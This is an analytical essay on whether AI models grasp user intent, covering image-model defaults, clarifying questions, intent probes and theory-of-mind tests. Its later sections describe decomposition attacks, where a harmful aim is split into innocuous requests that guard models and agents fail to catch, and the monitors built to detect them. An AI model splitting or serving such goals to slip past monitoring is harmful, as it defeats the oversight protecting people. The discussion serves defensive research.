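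In scenes where all three pictures from the open prompt had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of explicit requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture showed a man. A model that was filling in the likeliest meaning of "mover" should have drawn a woman once the prompt specified one.

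Some evidence suggests that these defaults begin before image generation starts. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied systems whose text encoder is a language model with built-in instructions for interpreting prompts. They converted the encoder's internal representation of prompts like "A botanist" back into text, and often found gendered words that weren't in the prompt. These words were much rarer without the instructions. The attributes in the recovered text matched those in the finished pictures 64% of the time.

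That figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. If the texts and the pictures each showed men 75% of the time, they would agree on gender in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases even if neither influenced the other. Removing the instructions also had little effect on the pictures. Qwen-Image's average score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890, on a scale from 0 (an even mix of demographic groups) to 1 (the most uneven). Most of the imbalance must therefore come from something else, which could be the language model itself or the image generator.

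New instructions written for each prompt had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.844. Dai and colleagues also changed the defaults by steering the encoder's output away from the stereotype. The average stereotype rating fell from 3.39 to 1.99 out of 5, but the share of pictures that still matched the prompt also fell, from 87.5% to 67.5%. Changes at the text stage can therefore alter the default, but this doesn't show that the default began there, since a change at one stage can compensate for a tendency in a later one.

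### Asking before drawing

A system can also ask the user about gaps in the description. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) has a language model list the ambiguous parts of a prompt and write questions about them before the system generates an image. The system in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) estimates how likely various details are and can ask about the most uncertain one.

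The most uncertain detail isn't always worth asking about. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use the example of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. They define the value of a question as

value = expected usefulness of the best picture after the answer − expected usefulness of the best picture now.

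To train an assistant to ask valuable questions, researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then wrote a full description for an image generator. It recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking anything, and 27.7% when it could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail. Training raised the second figure to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered only 13.6%, so training had improved its questions but not its guesses.

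The 14.8% is a rough estimate of how much an assistant can fill in correctly from a request alone, though some of it may be luck. The measure is strict because the details came from one particular photograph, and the request often gave no basis for inferring them. Many users would be happy with any of several different images of a breakfast table.

M R and colleagues also tested the assistant with 76 people, who each saw a photograph and tried to get a matching picture. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one. Both assistants' questions made the pictures more similar to the photographs, but the average gain in cosine similarity was almost twice as large with the trained one (0.0160 against 0.0085). However, these people could look at the photograph whenever the assistant asked about a detail, while somebody who has only a rough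 idea of a family breakfast may not know what wood the table should be.

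## Whether a model has grasped what a user wants

A user's intent is what they are trying to achieve by sending a message. Someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast may want to advertise tables or decorate a child's bedroom, and the same picture probably won't suit both. Readers infer characters' goals too, such as Diane's reason for buying grapefruit, but a chatbot also has to respond to the person whose goal it infers.

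A user's intent is easy to confuse with facts about them or with what would be good for them. Suppose a user writes that they rarely show people what they make but are proud of this one, then adds, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The message contains no explicit request. It suggests that the user is an amateur, and it might be good for them to hear that the roof will leak, but they most likely want somebody to appreciate the birdhouse. A model could recognise this and still prioritise the leak.

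### What is said and what is meant

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what they mean by it. If a guest by an open window says "It's cold in here", the words describe the temperature, but the guest probably means that somebody should close the window.

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) summarises how Grice thought listeners work out what a speaker implies. Listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, so they expect them to give enough information, tell the truth, stay relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. This resembles a bridging inference, because it makes sense of a remark that would otherwise not fit. But speakers normally want listeners to recognise what they mean, whereas a user may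 want to hide some of their purposes.

Sato and colleagues gave models 520 questions about irony, indirect requests and other remarks that aren't meant literally. Adding a short summary of Grice's theory to the prompt, with an instruction to reason accordingly, raised every model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points. Most models improved slightly even when the prompt only named the theory, which suggests that they had not been using everything they had learned. But the results concern strategic inference, because every question asked the model to interpret a remark, and chatbot users rarely ask a model to work out what they mean.

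### What the sender of the birdhouse wants

In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), independent researcher Alex Kwon looked for signs of the user's intent in a model's hidden state rather than asking the model about it. The study covers 60 objects, including the birdhouse. For each object, Kwon wrote two messages with identical endings but different openings. One opening suggests that the sender wants recognition, while in the other the sender asks for blunt criticism. Kwon then tested whether a probe could distinguish the two messages using the model's hidden state just before it began to reply.

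Kwon used eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. The lexical baseline scored 48% on the new phrasings, which is about chance. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the probe scored 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. This increase suggests that the model computes the intent over several layers. When Kwon used wording that revealed the intent, the probe scored 100% even at layer 6.

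The best probes reached 100% in all six models, which came from four families. They also reached 99% in the two models that Kwon tested with pretraining only, so post-training didn't create the representation.

Only the critical version of these messages contains an instruction, so the probe might have detected the instruction instead of the intent. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which the other sender also gives an instruction, asking the model just to celebrate. Across four models, the probes scored between 89% and 100%, compared with 69% for the lexical baseline.

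In a harder test, the sender never states a preference. The object is either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or an addition to the sender's portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes identified the intended wish 87–95% of the time in the six models and 93% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The lexical baseline scored 65%, so individual words explain only part of the probes' accuracy.

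A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio. To check whether the probe was detecting warmth, Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Guessing would score 50%, and the probe scored 83% in the small Qwen model but only 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 75–80%. Warmth alone can't explain these scores, but they are lower than the original ones, so part of what the probe learned seems to depend on the kind of situation.

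### Unwanted feedback

Kwon also checked whether the models respected the wish for recognition or offered feedback anyway. Llama 8B respected it in 57% of replies, Qwen 7B in 60% and Qwen 3B in 65%. The other three models did so in 82–93%, and the 32-billion-parameter model in about 78%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since a 7-billion-parameter Mistral was among the models that did well.

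These figures come from the first set of messages, where the opening made the wish fairly plain and the probe scored 100%. Kwon reports that the failure was weaker and less consistent in the messages about birthday presents and portfolios, because a personal setting already encourages a warm reply. The study therefore shows that models can represent an unstated wish, and that some models often fail to act on a wish that is easier to detect, but it doesn't clearly show both for the same messages.

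Kwon describes the sender's intent as "discarded", which seems too strong. The three models that did badly gave feedback to 68–80% of the senders who had asked for criticism and to 35–43% of those who wanted recognition. Intent evidently affected the replies, though less than it should have.

Some of the failures are also mild. One reply called the news exciting and then offered "any feedback or guidance you need". Another offered to read the sender's short story and give feedback if they shared it. The messages say "here it is" with nothing attached, so an offer of feedback may partly be a request for the missing object.

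The scoring seems sound. Kwon used a list of phrases to detect offers of feedback, and its results matched the majority judgment of three human raters, one of them Kwon, on 88% of the 60 replies they checked.

Telling Qwen 3B explicitly about the sender's intent raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 93%, but a vague reminder to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. Kwon attributes the drop to the model taking the reminder as permission to help, but the study doesn't test this. Suitable replies fell from 39 to 27 out of 60, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is a good reason to test such reminders before relying on them.

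### Does the model use what the probe finds?

To test whether the intent could influence the replies, Kwon steered Qwen 3B along a direction that separates the two intents. At layer 30, increasing the steering strength raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 82% and then 98%, but any further increase made the text incoherent. With objects that Kwon had not used to choose the layer and strength, steering raised the share from 70% to 100% in Qwen 3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama 8B.

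Steering the same models towards recognition also made them less likely to give feedback to people who had asked for criticism. The share who received it fell from about 80% to about 10% in Qwen 3B and 7B, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Steering may have made the models treat everybody as wanting recognition, or it may just have suppressed feedback.

Kwon favours the first explanation because the steering direction was almost unrelated to a second direction, fitted to whether a reply contained feedback (cosine 0.09–0.13). This is some support, but Kwon concedes that the second direction was a noisy estimate. The best of 48 random directions of the same strength also scored nearly as high as the steering direction, with 13 against 14 in Qwen 3B and 15 against 16 in Qwen 7B, on a measure with a maximum of 24.

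Even if Kwon's explanation is right, steering shows how a model responds to a strong added signal, not how much it normally relies on its own. At layer 24, where the probe already detected intent perfectly, steering Qwen 3B hardly changed its replies. Kwon takes this as a sign that models represent intent some layers before they act on it, but notes that the same delay is common for information that models do use. A more informative experiment would swap the intent patterns of the two birdhouse messages, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped the spider for an ant. If the model used the pattern, the proud sender should get criticism and the other sender praise.

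Kwon also tested messages whose senders wanted either support or a solution but didn't say which. Probes identified what the sender wanted 71–86% of the time, against a baseline of 57%, but steering worked no better than steering in random directions. Kwon's preregistered test of why some models act on the intent and others don't was inconclusive. Switching off individual attention heads in the later layers did not restore suitable replies.

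All the models have open weights and at most 32 billion parameters. A single author designed the study and wrote its messages. Current commercial models may respect such wishes much more often. Outside researchers can test these models' replies but can't inspect their hidden states to see whether the same separation exists.

### Knowing what Mary knows

Models also fail to apply what they can work out about people in stories. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, which are whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question. A later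 version of the study includes newer models such as GPT-5.

| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, far below chance, because it mostly answered as if Mary knew about the mould. Reasoning step by step didn't always help. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't have known about.

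Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question helped much more, and they could often use it to answer the later ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on what the character would do rose to 82.8%, and Claude's to 96.9%. On whether the action was reasonable, GPT-4o reached only 42.2%, but Claude reached 84.1%.

The low scores may be partly due to the question about reasonableness, since "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the mould. The question about her next action is clearer, because Gu and colleagues kept only stories where three annotators agreed on the likely action. But a two-sentence story that mentions mould still gives the reader some reason to expect the mould to matter, as Grice's maxim of relevance would suggest.

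A follow-up, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to apply such knowledge or have it and fail to use it. Llama 3.1 8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. (Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers run the test.)

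This favours the second explanation for many of the errors, though Saxena and colleagues point out that a reminder may supply something the model lacked. Giving Llama an answered question from a related story raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap was much smaller on another set of stories, at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third set, one model did better at applying than at recognising.

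Unlike Kwon's study, SimpleToM asks the model directly what Mary knows. It shows that a model can answer a question correctly and then fail to use the answer, while Kwon's probes found information that nobody had asked for. SimpleToM also concerns what a character knows, not what a user wants. Both studies are still relevant to the mistake of judging what a model has worked out by a single reply.

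### From a bad reply to a failure of understanding

When a chatbot criticises the birdhouse, people may reason as follows.

1. The reply did not give the user what they wanted.
2. A model that understood what the user wanted would have given it to them.
3. So the model did not understand.

The first premise is harder to establish outside an experiment. Kwon decided what each sender wanted, but a real person who is proud of a birdhouse might also welcome a suggestion about the roof.

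The second premise is not generally true. A model may understand that a user wants a working program and still write one with a bug. A developer may have instructed it to offer feedback on everything. Or it may fail to apply what it has worked out, as GPT-4o apparently did with Mary.

Failure to understand is a good explanation when a model gives much the same reply whatever the user wants, across many phrasings, and an explicit reminder doesn't help. Kwon's three weaker models don't meet these conditions, because their replies varied with the sender's intent.

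### From a probe to understanding

Kwon's results invite the opposite argument.

1. A probe can tell from the hidden state whether the user wants recognition or criticism.
2. So the model represents what the user wants.
3. A model that represents what the user wants has understood it.

The first premise holds for Kwon's messages, with good controls. The second needs more support, because the probe only has to choose between two labels that Kwon supplied, and it could do so using anything that reliably accompanies them. Warmth was one candidate. Stakes are another, since a portfolio involves higher stakes than a birthday present, and the model might represent the stakes without working out what the sender wants to hear.

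The probe may also detect a wish without distinguishing whose it is. Suppose a user pastes in a friend's message asking for blunt criticism of a birdhouse, but the user wants only the spelling corrected. If the probe still detected a wish for criticism, its output would show only that someone in the text wants criticism.

The third premise doesn't require the representation to affect what the model does, and in the object-counting experiments some of the information that could be decoded with probes had no effect on the answer. A model that represented every user's intent but never acted on it would satisfy this premise, yet few people would say it had understood its users in any useful sense.

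### What would count as evidence

No single test is enough, but four kinds of evidence together would make a good case that a model has grasped a user's intent.

| Evidence | Test with the birdhouse | Kwon's results |
|---|---|---|
| The intent is decodable beyond the words | A probe beats the lexical baseline | Yes, including for unstated wishes |
| It is stable under rephrasing | The probe works on new wordings and in new situations | Yes for new wordings, less so between warm and neutral situations |
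| The model uses it | Exchanging the intent patterns of two messages exchanges the replies | Steering changes the replies, but nobody has tried the exchange |
| It shows in what the model does | The reply suits the sender, or asks a question that would settle what they want | Suitable in 57–93% of replies to senders who wanted recognition; questions not tested |

The first two concern what the model represents, and the last two concern how it uses that representation. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial model's replies, but they can still vary the messages in the same way. If they change the sender's intent and keep the message's ending, the reply should change. If they keep the intent and change the wording, the reply should not change much. They need to include both senders who want recognition and senders who don't, because a model that praised everybody would satisfy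 everyone in the first group.

A clarifying question can also be good evidence of understanding, if the user's message leaves their wishes unclear. When someone writes only that they have finished a birdhouse, it is sensible to ask, "Would you like suggestions, or did you just want to show me?", but not when they have already asked for blunt criticism. Researchers should therefore check whether the model asks less often when the message makes clear what the user wants, because a model that asks everyone the same question may only have learned that people like being asked.

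Training made the image assistant described earlier better at asking what a user wants, but not at guessing it. The assistant had still learned what it needed to find out, which is part of grasping a request. *What Prompts Don't Say*, the study of unstated requirements, scored only finished outputs, so it doesn't show how many of the unmet requirements a model could have discovered by asking.

### Instructions as evidence

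A model's developer partly decides how far the model should go beyond a user's words. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't cover.

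Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises this as grasping what people want instead of following instructions word for word. But the Spec also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. One of its examples, an angry email that the user may later regret, shows the difference between what somebody intends and what would be good for them. The model can raise the possibility of regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of a change of mind as the user's decision.

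On this approach, a model treats the user's instructions, earlier conversations and other context as evidence of what the user wants. But preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article. If the sender of the birdhouse asks for blunt criticism, the model should give it, even if an earlier conversation suggests that they prefer praise. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a model also shouldn't take sides on a question just because it thinks the user would like to hear that.

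When the situation is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake could have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. KIberblick describes an example from the Spec in which an agent pays a user's bills automatically. If the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent should check with the user before paying. The user's general instruction covers the bill, but it is weak evidence that they want to send money to a new account.

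OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes. The requirement that a model distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred may be especially difficult to meet. Kwon trained a probe on messages that made the user's wish fairly plain, then tested it on 23 handwritten messages that didn't, such as one from somebody who was six months sober and wanted to tell someone. The probe classified all 23 correctly, so the models may represent stated and inferred wishes in much the same way. The difference could still be present elsewhere in the hidden state, and a researcher could look for it by training a second probe to tell whether the user had stated the wish or only implied it.

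## Recognising a goal spread over several requests

A user who asks a chatbot about trains to Lisbon, then hotels there, then restaurants open on Sundays is probably planning a trip, although no message mentions one. Inferring this requires connecting several messages, whereas one was enough to infer what the birdhouse's sender wanted. The same kind of inference matters for safety because of decomposition attacks, in which somebody splits a harmful aim into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines such an attack as a series of requests that together achieve the aim although no single request does.

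Either the assistant or a monitor might notice the user's overall goal. The assistant reads the requests in order to answer them, and nobody asks it what the user is trying to achieve overall, so it would have to infer the goal unprompted. A monitor is a separate system that reads the conversation and flags anything harmful. Its task is to work out what the user is trying to achieve, so its inference is strategic.

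### An argument from reading research

The minimalist hypothesis holds that people reading without a special goal infer little beyond what connects neighbouring sentences. It suggests the following argument.

1. Readers make a bridging inference only when neighbouring statements don't connect without it.
2. Separate, well-formed requests leave no such gap.
3. So a reader who infers only what local coherence needs will not infer the overall goal.

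The premise about bridging is disputed even for human readers. People slowed down when Mary the vegetarian ordered a cheeseburger, although the order fitted the sentences just before it. Constructionists would also expect a reader to wonder why somebody is asking about trains and hotels, whether or not the messages connect. A gap isn't always enough to prompt an inference either, since readers who knew too little about propellants often missed the link in the spray-can text. Someone who doesn't know what several technical requests could achieve together could miss the link between them for the same reason.

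Separate requests probably leave no gap for a reader to fill. Sentences in a story are supposed to belong together, so a reader who can't connect them looks for a link, but people talking to a chatbot often change the subject. Even a request that refers back to an earlier one, such as "book the cheaper hotel", makes sense to a reader who identifies the hotel and never thinks about the trip. A coherent request may still prompt a reader to think about its purpose if it is odd, for example if it asks for a detail that few people would need.

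More importantly, minimalism is a theory of human reading, and there is little reason to expect it to apply to language models. It assumes that readers process only a few sentences at once, whereas a model can draw on the whole conversation just as quickly as on the last few sentences. Predicting the next token also rewards the use of wider context, as when Claude's continuation of an article depended on a botanist's nationality.

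But a model with access to the parts may not combine them, just as the small models knew two facts but couldn't join them. The argument describes one way an assistant could miss a goal, and only experiments can show whether a particular model misses goals this way. The argument doesn't apply to monitors, which read with a special purpose.

### When a goal becomes recognisable

A reader can't be blamed for missing a goal before there is any evidence of it, so Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful transcript. They base all three on what the AI agent does, not on what the user writes.

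- The evidence onset is the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful.
- The goal onset is the first message in which it commits to the harmful goal itself.
- The execution onset is its first tool call from then on, or the goal onset if no tool call follows.

The harm window runs from the evidence onset to the execution onset, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside it. In one transcript with messages numbered 0 to 71, the three points are messages 25, 67 and 68. A first flag at message 1 would be far too early, and one at message 71 would come after the harm.

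Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, ask instead when the user will have received enough help. Their critical turn is

the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply about to be sent, contains enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal.

Because the assistant's replies count, two users who send identical requests may reach this point at different turns, or one may never reach it because the replies stay general.

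Neither definition quite identifies when a reader could recognise the goal. A reader might guess the trip to Lisbon before the assistant has booked anything, and so before any onset based on the agent's actions. A user might also collect enough information for a harmful goal without having that goal. Shen and colleagues know the goal when they label a conversation, but a monitor has to infer it.

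At thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts, most monitors in the benchmark flagged 78–96% of the harmful decomposition transcripts. But only 14–50% of the harmful transcripts had their first flag inside the harm window, and almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps and only one had no harmful content before it, so the scoring may have counted some good inferences as mistakes. The start of the window is also uncertain, because language models labelled it and two of them chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of 40 transcripts.

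### Four ways to miss the goal

If an assistant answers every request and nobody notices the harmful goal, there are at least four possible explanations. They call for different remedies, and different observations would support them.

| Failure | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The parts never reach the same reader | Show one reader all the requests | It now recognises the goal |
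| The reader has the parts but doesn't combine them | Ask whether the requests could serve one purpose | It catches more harmful cases without flagging more harmless ones |
| The model represents the goal but doesn't act on it | Probe the hidden state before the reply, then strengthen what the probe finds | The probe beats a lexical baseline, and the reply changes |
| The evidence is too weak to justify acting | Compare how often innocent users send the same requests | Even an ideal reader couldn't tell the two groups apart well enough |

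*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that when harmful tasks were split up, three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged about 97% of the individual parts to be harmless. AI agents also refused far fewer harmful tasks when the tasks were split. But the researchers cleared the conversation history between parts, so no agent ever had all of them, and the result doesn't show whether the agents could have combined them.

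Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that judging a user's requests together worked better than judging each alone, although precision fell as the share of harmless requests grew. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough suspicion accumulates. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while flagging 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. Spreading a goal over several requests or accounts therefore explains some of the misses, but the new monitor still missed about a third of the attacks, and its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

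Shen and colleagues gave the guard model Llama Guard the whole conversation, including the reply about to be sent. It let through 99.8% of the harmful conversations and the same share of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them even with all the parts available. A small general model, Qwen3-4B, missed 71% of the harmful conversations and wrongly stopped 25% of the harmless ones. After training for this task, it missed 18% and wrongly stopped 17%. Both error rates fell, so the conversations must have contained evidence that the untrained model wasn't using.

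The untrained model may have lacked knowledge, though, rather than the ability to combine what it read. After training only on conversations about chemistry, it missed 50% of the harmful conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity, so part of what it learned was evidently specific to the subject.

Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor that saw only the agent's current message gave a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one about 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a monitor that read the whole conversation. The single-message monitor serves much the same purpose as a lexical baseline, and it shows that most of the success on this benchmark doesn't require combining information from several messages.

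Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, offers a way to separate unused evidence from missing evidence. Take a monitor's accuracy as the average of the share of harmful cases it catches and the share of harmless cases it lets through. Then

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently harmful and harmless cases are distributed in what the monitor sees. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.2, for example, no monitor can do better than 60%, however capable it is. Xu divides the remaining shortfall into a part due to missing knowledge and a part due to evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't.

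In Xu's experiment, nine models judged whether a reply had leaked another customer's data. When the evidence was always present, telling the models what to check raised their accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the evidence was missing, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with this hint. The experiment covered data leaks, not decomposition attacks, but a similar hint could be tested on goals split over several requests. If the hint makes the monitor more accurate, the requests contained the evidence. The monitor might instead flag more of everything, which would mean the hint had changed its threshold without improving its understanding.

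Models can represent what a user wants and still give an unsuitable reply, so an assistant might represent a harmful goal spread over several requests and still comply. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an added component to read the conversation and steer the model towards the safe behaviour it shows when the user states the aim outright. This reduced the success rate of attacks to below 8%. But the added component may have combined the requests itself, in which case the original model needn't have represented the goal.

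*THRD* (2026) cites evidence that models identify harmful content better when they evaluate text than when they generate it. That also fits this explanation, but an instruction to evaluate may prompt the inference. A probe would provide more direct evidence if it could distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones containing nearly the same requests.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that you can't always tell from the requests alone whether they come from one person who pools the answers or from several innocent users, because the requests can be identical in both cases. In less extreme cases, the requests favour a harmful explanation, but too weakly to settle the question.

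### How much six weak clues prove

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the combined evidence:

odds of misuse after the requests = odds before × (probability of the requests from a misuser ÷ probability of the requests from an innocent user).

Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 is a misuser, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. The user sends six requests, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an innocent user. If the requests are independent within each group, the ratios multiply:

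1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4.

The probability of misuse rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 8,800. A reader who has noticed every clue and combined them correctly should still conclude that this user is almost certainly innocent. For misuse to be as likely as not, a misuser would have to be nearly seven times as likely as an innocent user to make each of the six requests. If a misuser were only 1.5 times as likely to make each one, it would take 29 requests.

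Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can change the result in either direction. Someone who asks about trains to Lisbon is likely to ask about hotels there too, whatever the purpose of the trip. Similarly, if anyone who sends the first of the six requests tends to send the other five, those five add almost no evidence, so the combined ratio would stay near 1.5 and the probability of misuse would be only about 1 in 67,000.

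The opposite happens when each request is common but innocent people hardly ever need all six. Suppose that 1 in 10 misusers sends the full set, and 1 in a million innocent users does. The ratio is then 100,000, and misuse is about as likely as not, even if each request alone is weak evidence. Inferring a goal is most useful in this case, because a reader who can think of a harmful purpose that requires all six, but no ordinary one, has a reason to treat the set as stronger evidence than the six requests considered separately. But failing to think of an ordinary purpose is poor evidence that there isn't one, especially in a field the reader doesn't know well.

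The same calculation applies to a monitor's flags. The monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of Pramod and colleagues' harmful decomposition transcripts, at a threshold set to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. If it flagged the full 10%, a flag would multiply the odds of misuse by about 10. The benchmark has nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, so about nine flags in ten would be correct. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, about 1 flag in 10,500 would be correct. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid scores that depend on the proportion of harmful transcripts.

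### What a mistake costs innocent users

Whether a small probability justifies acting depends on the action. In a simple model, acting is worthwhile if

probability of misuse × harm prevented > probability of innocence × cost to an innocent user.

At 1 in 8,800, an action is justified only if the harm it prevents is at least about 8,800 times the harm it does to an innocent user. Closing an account would rarely meet that condition, except where the possible harm is extreme. A closer check by a second model might meet it easily, because most users would never notice. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built works roughly this way. It runs its more intensive check only on a few suspicious groups and adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence that scores two hypotheses about the conversation before choosing a response, which is similar to comparing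 the odds.

An assistant can also ask what the user is working on. An innocent user can easily answer, and may reveal an ordinary purpose that the assistant hadn't considered. The answer is weaker evidence than one about a birdhouse, because someone planning misuse has a reason to lie.

Under Shen and colleagues' definition, the user doesn't have enough to cause the harm before the critical turn, so stopping the conversation earlier isn't needed to prevent the harm and denies innocent people useful answers. Their trained monitor stopped 41% of harmful conversations at exactly the right turn and another 41% too early.

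It wrongly stopped 17% of harmless conversations, but that share would probably be much smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose harmless conversations with the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. However, a chemist or a security engineer may send all six suspicious requests in an ordinary week, so a monitor calibrated on the average user will make most of its mistakes about people like them. Linking requests across accounts could reduce those mistakes by providing more context, but it would also mean examining the activity of many people who have done nothing suspicious.
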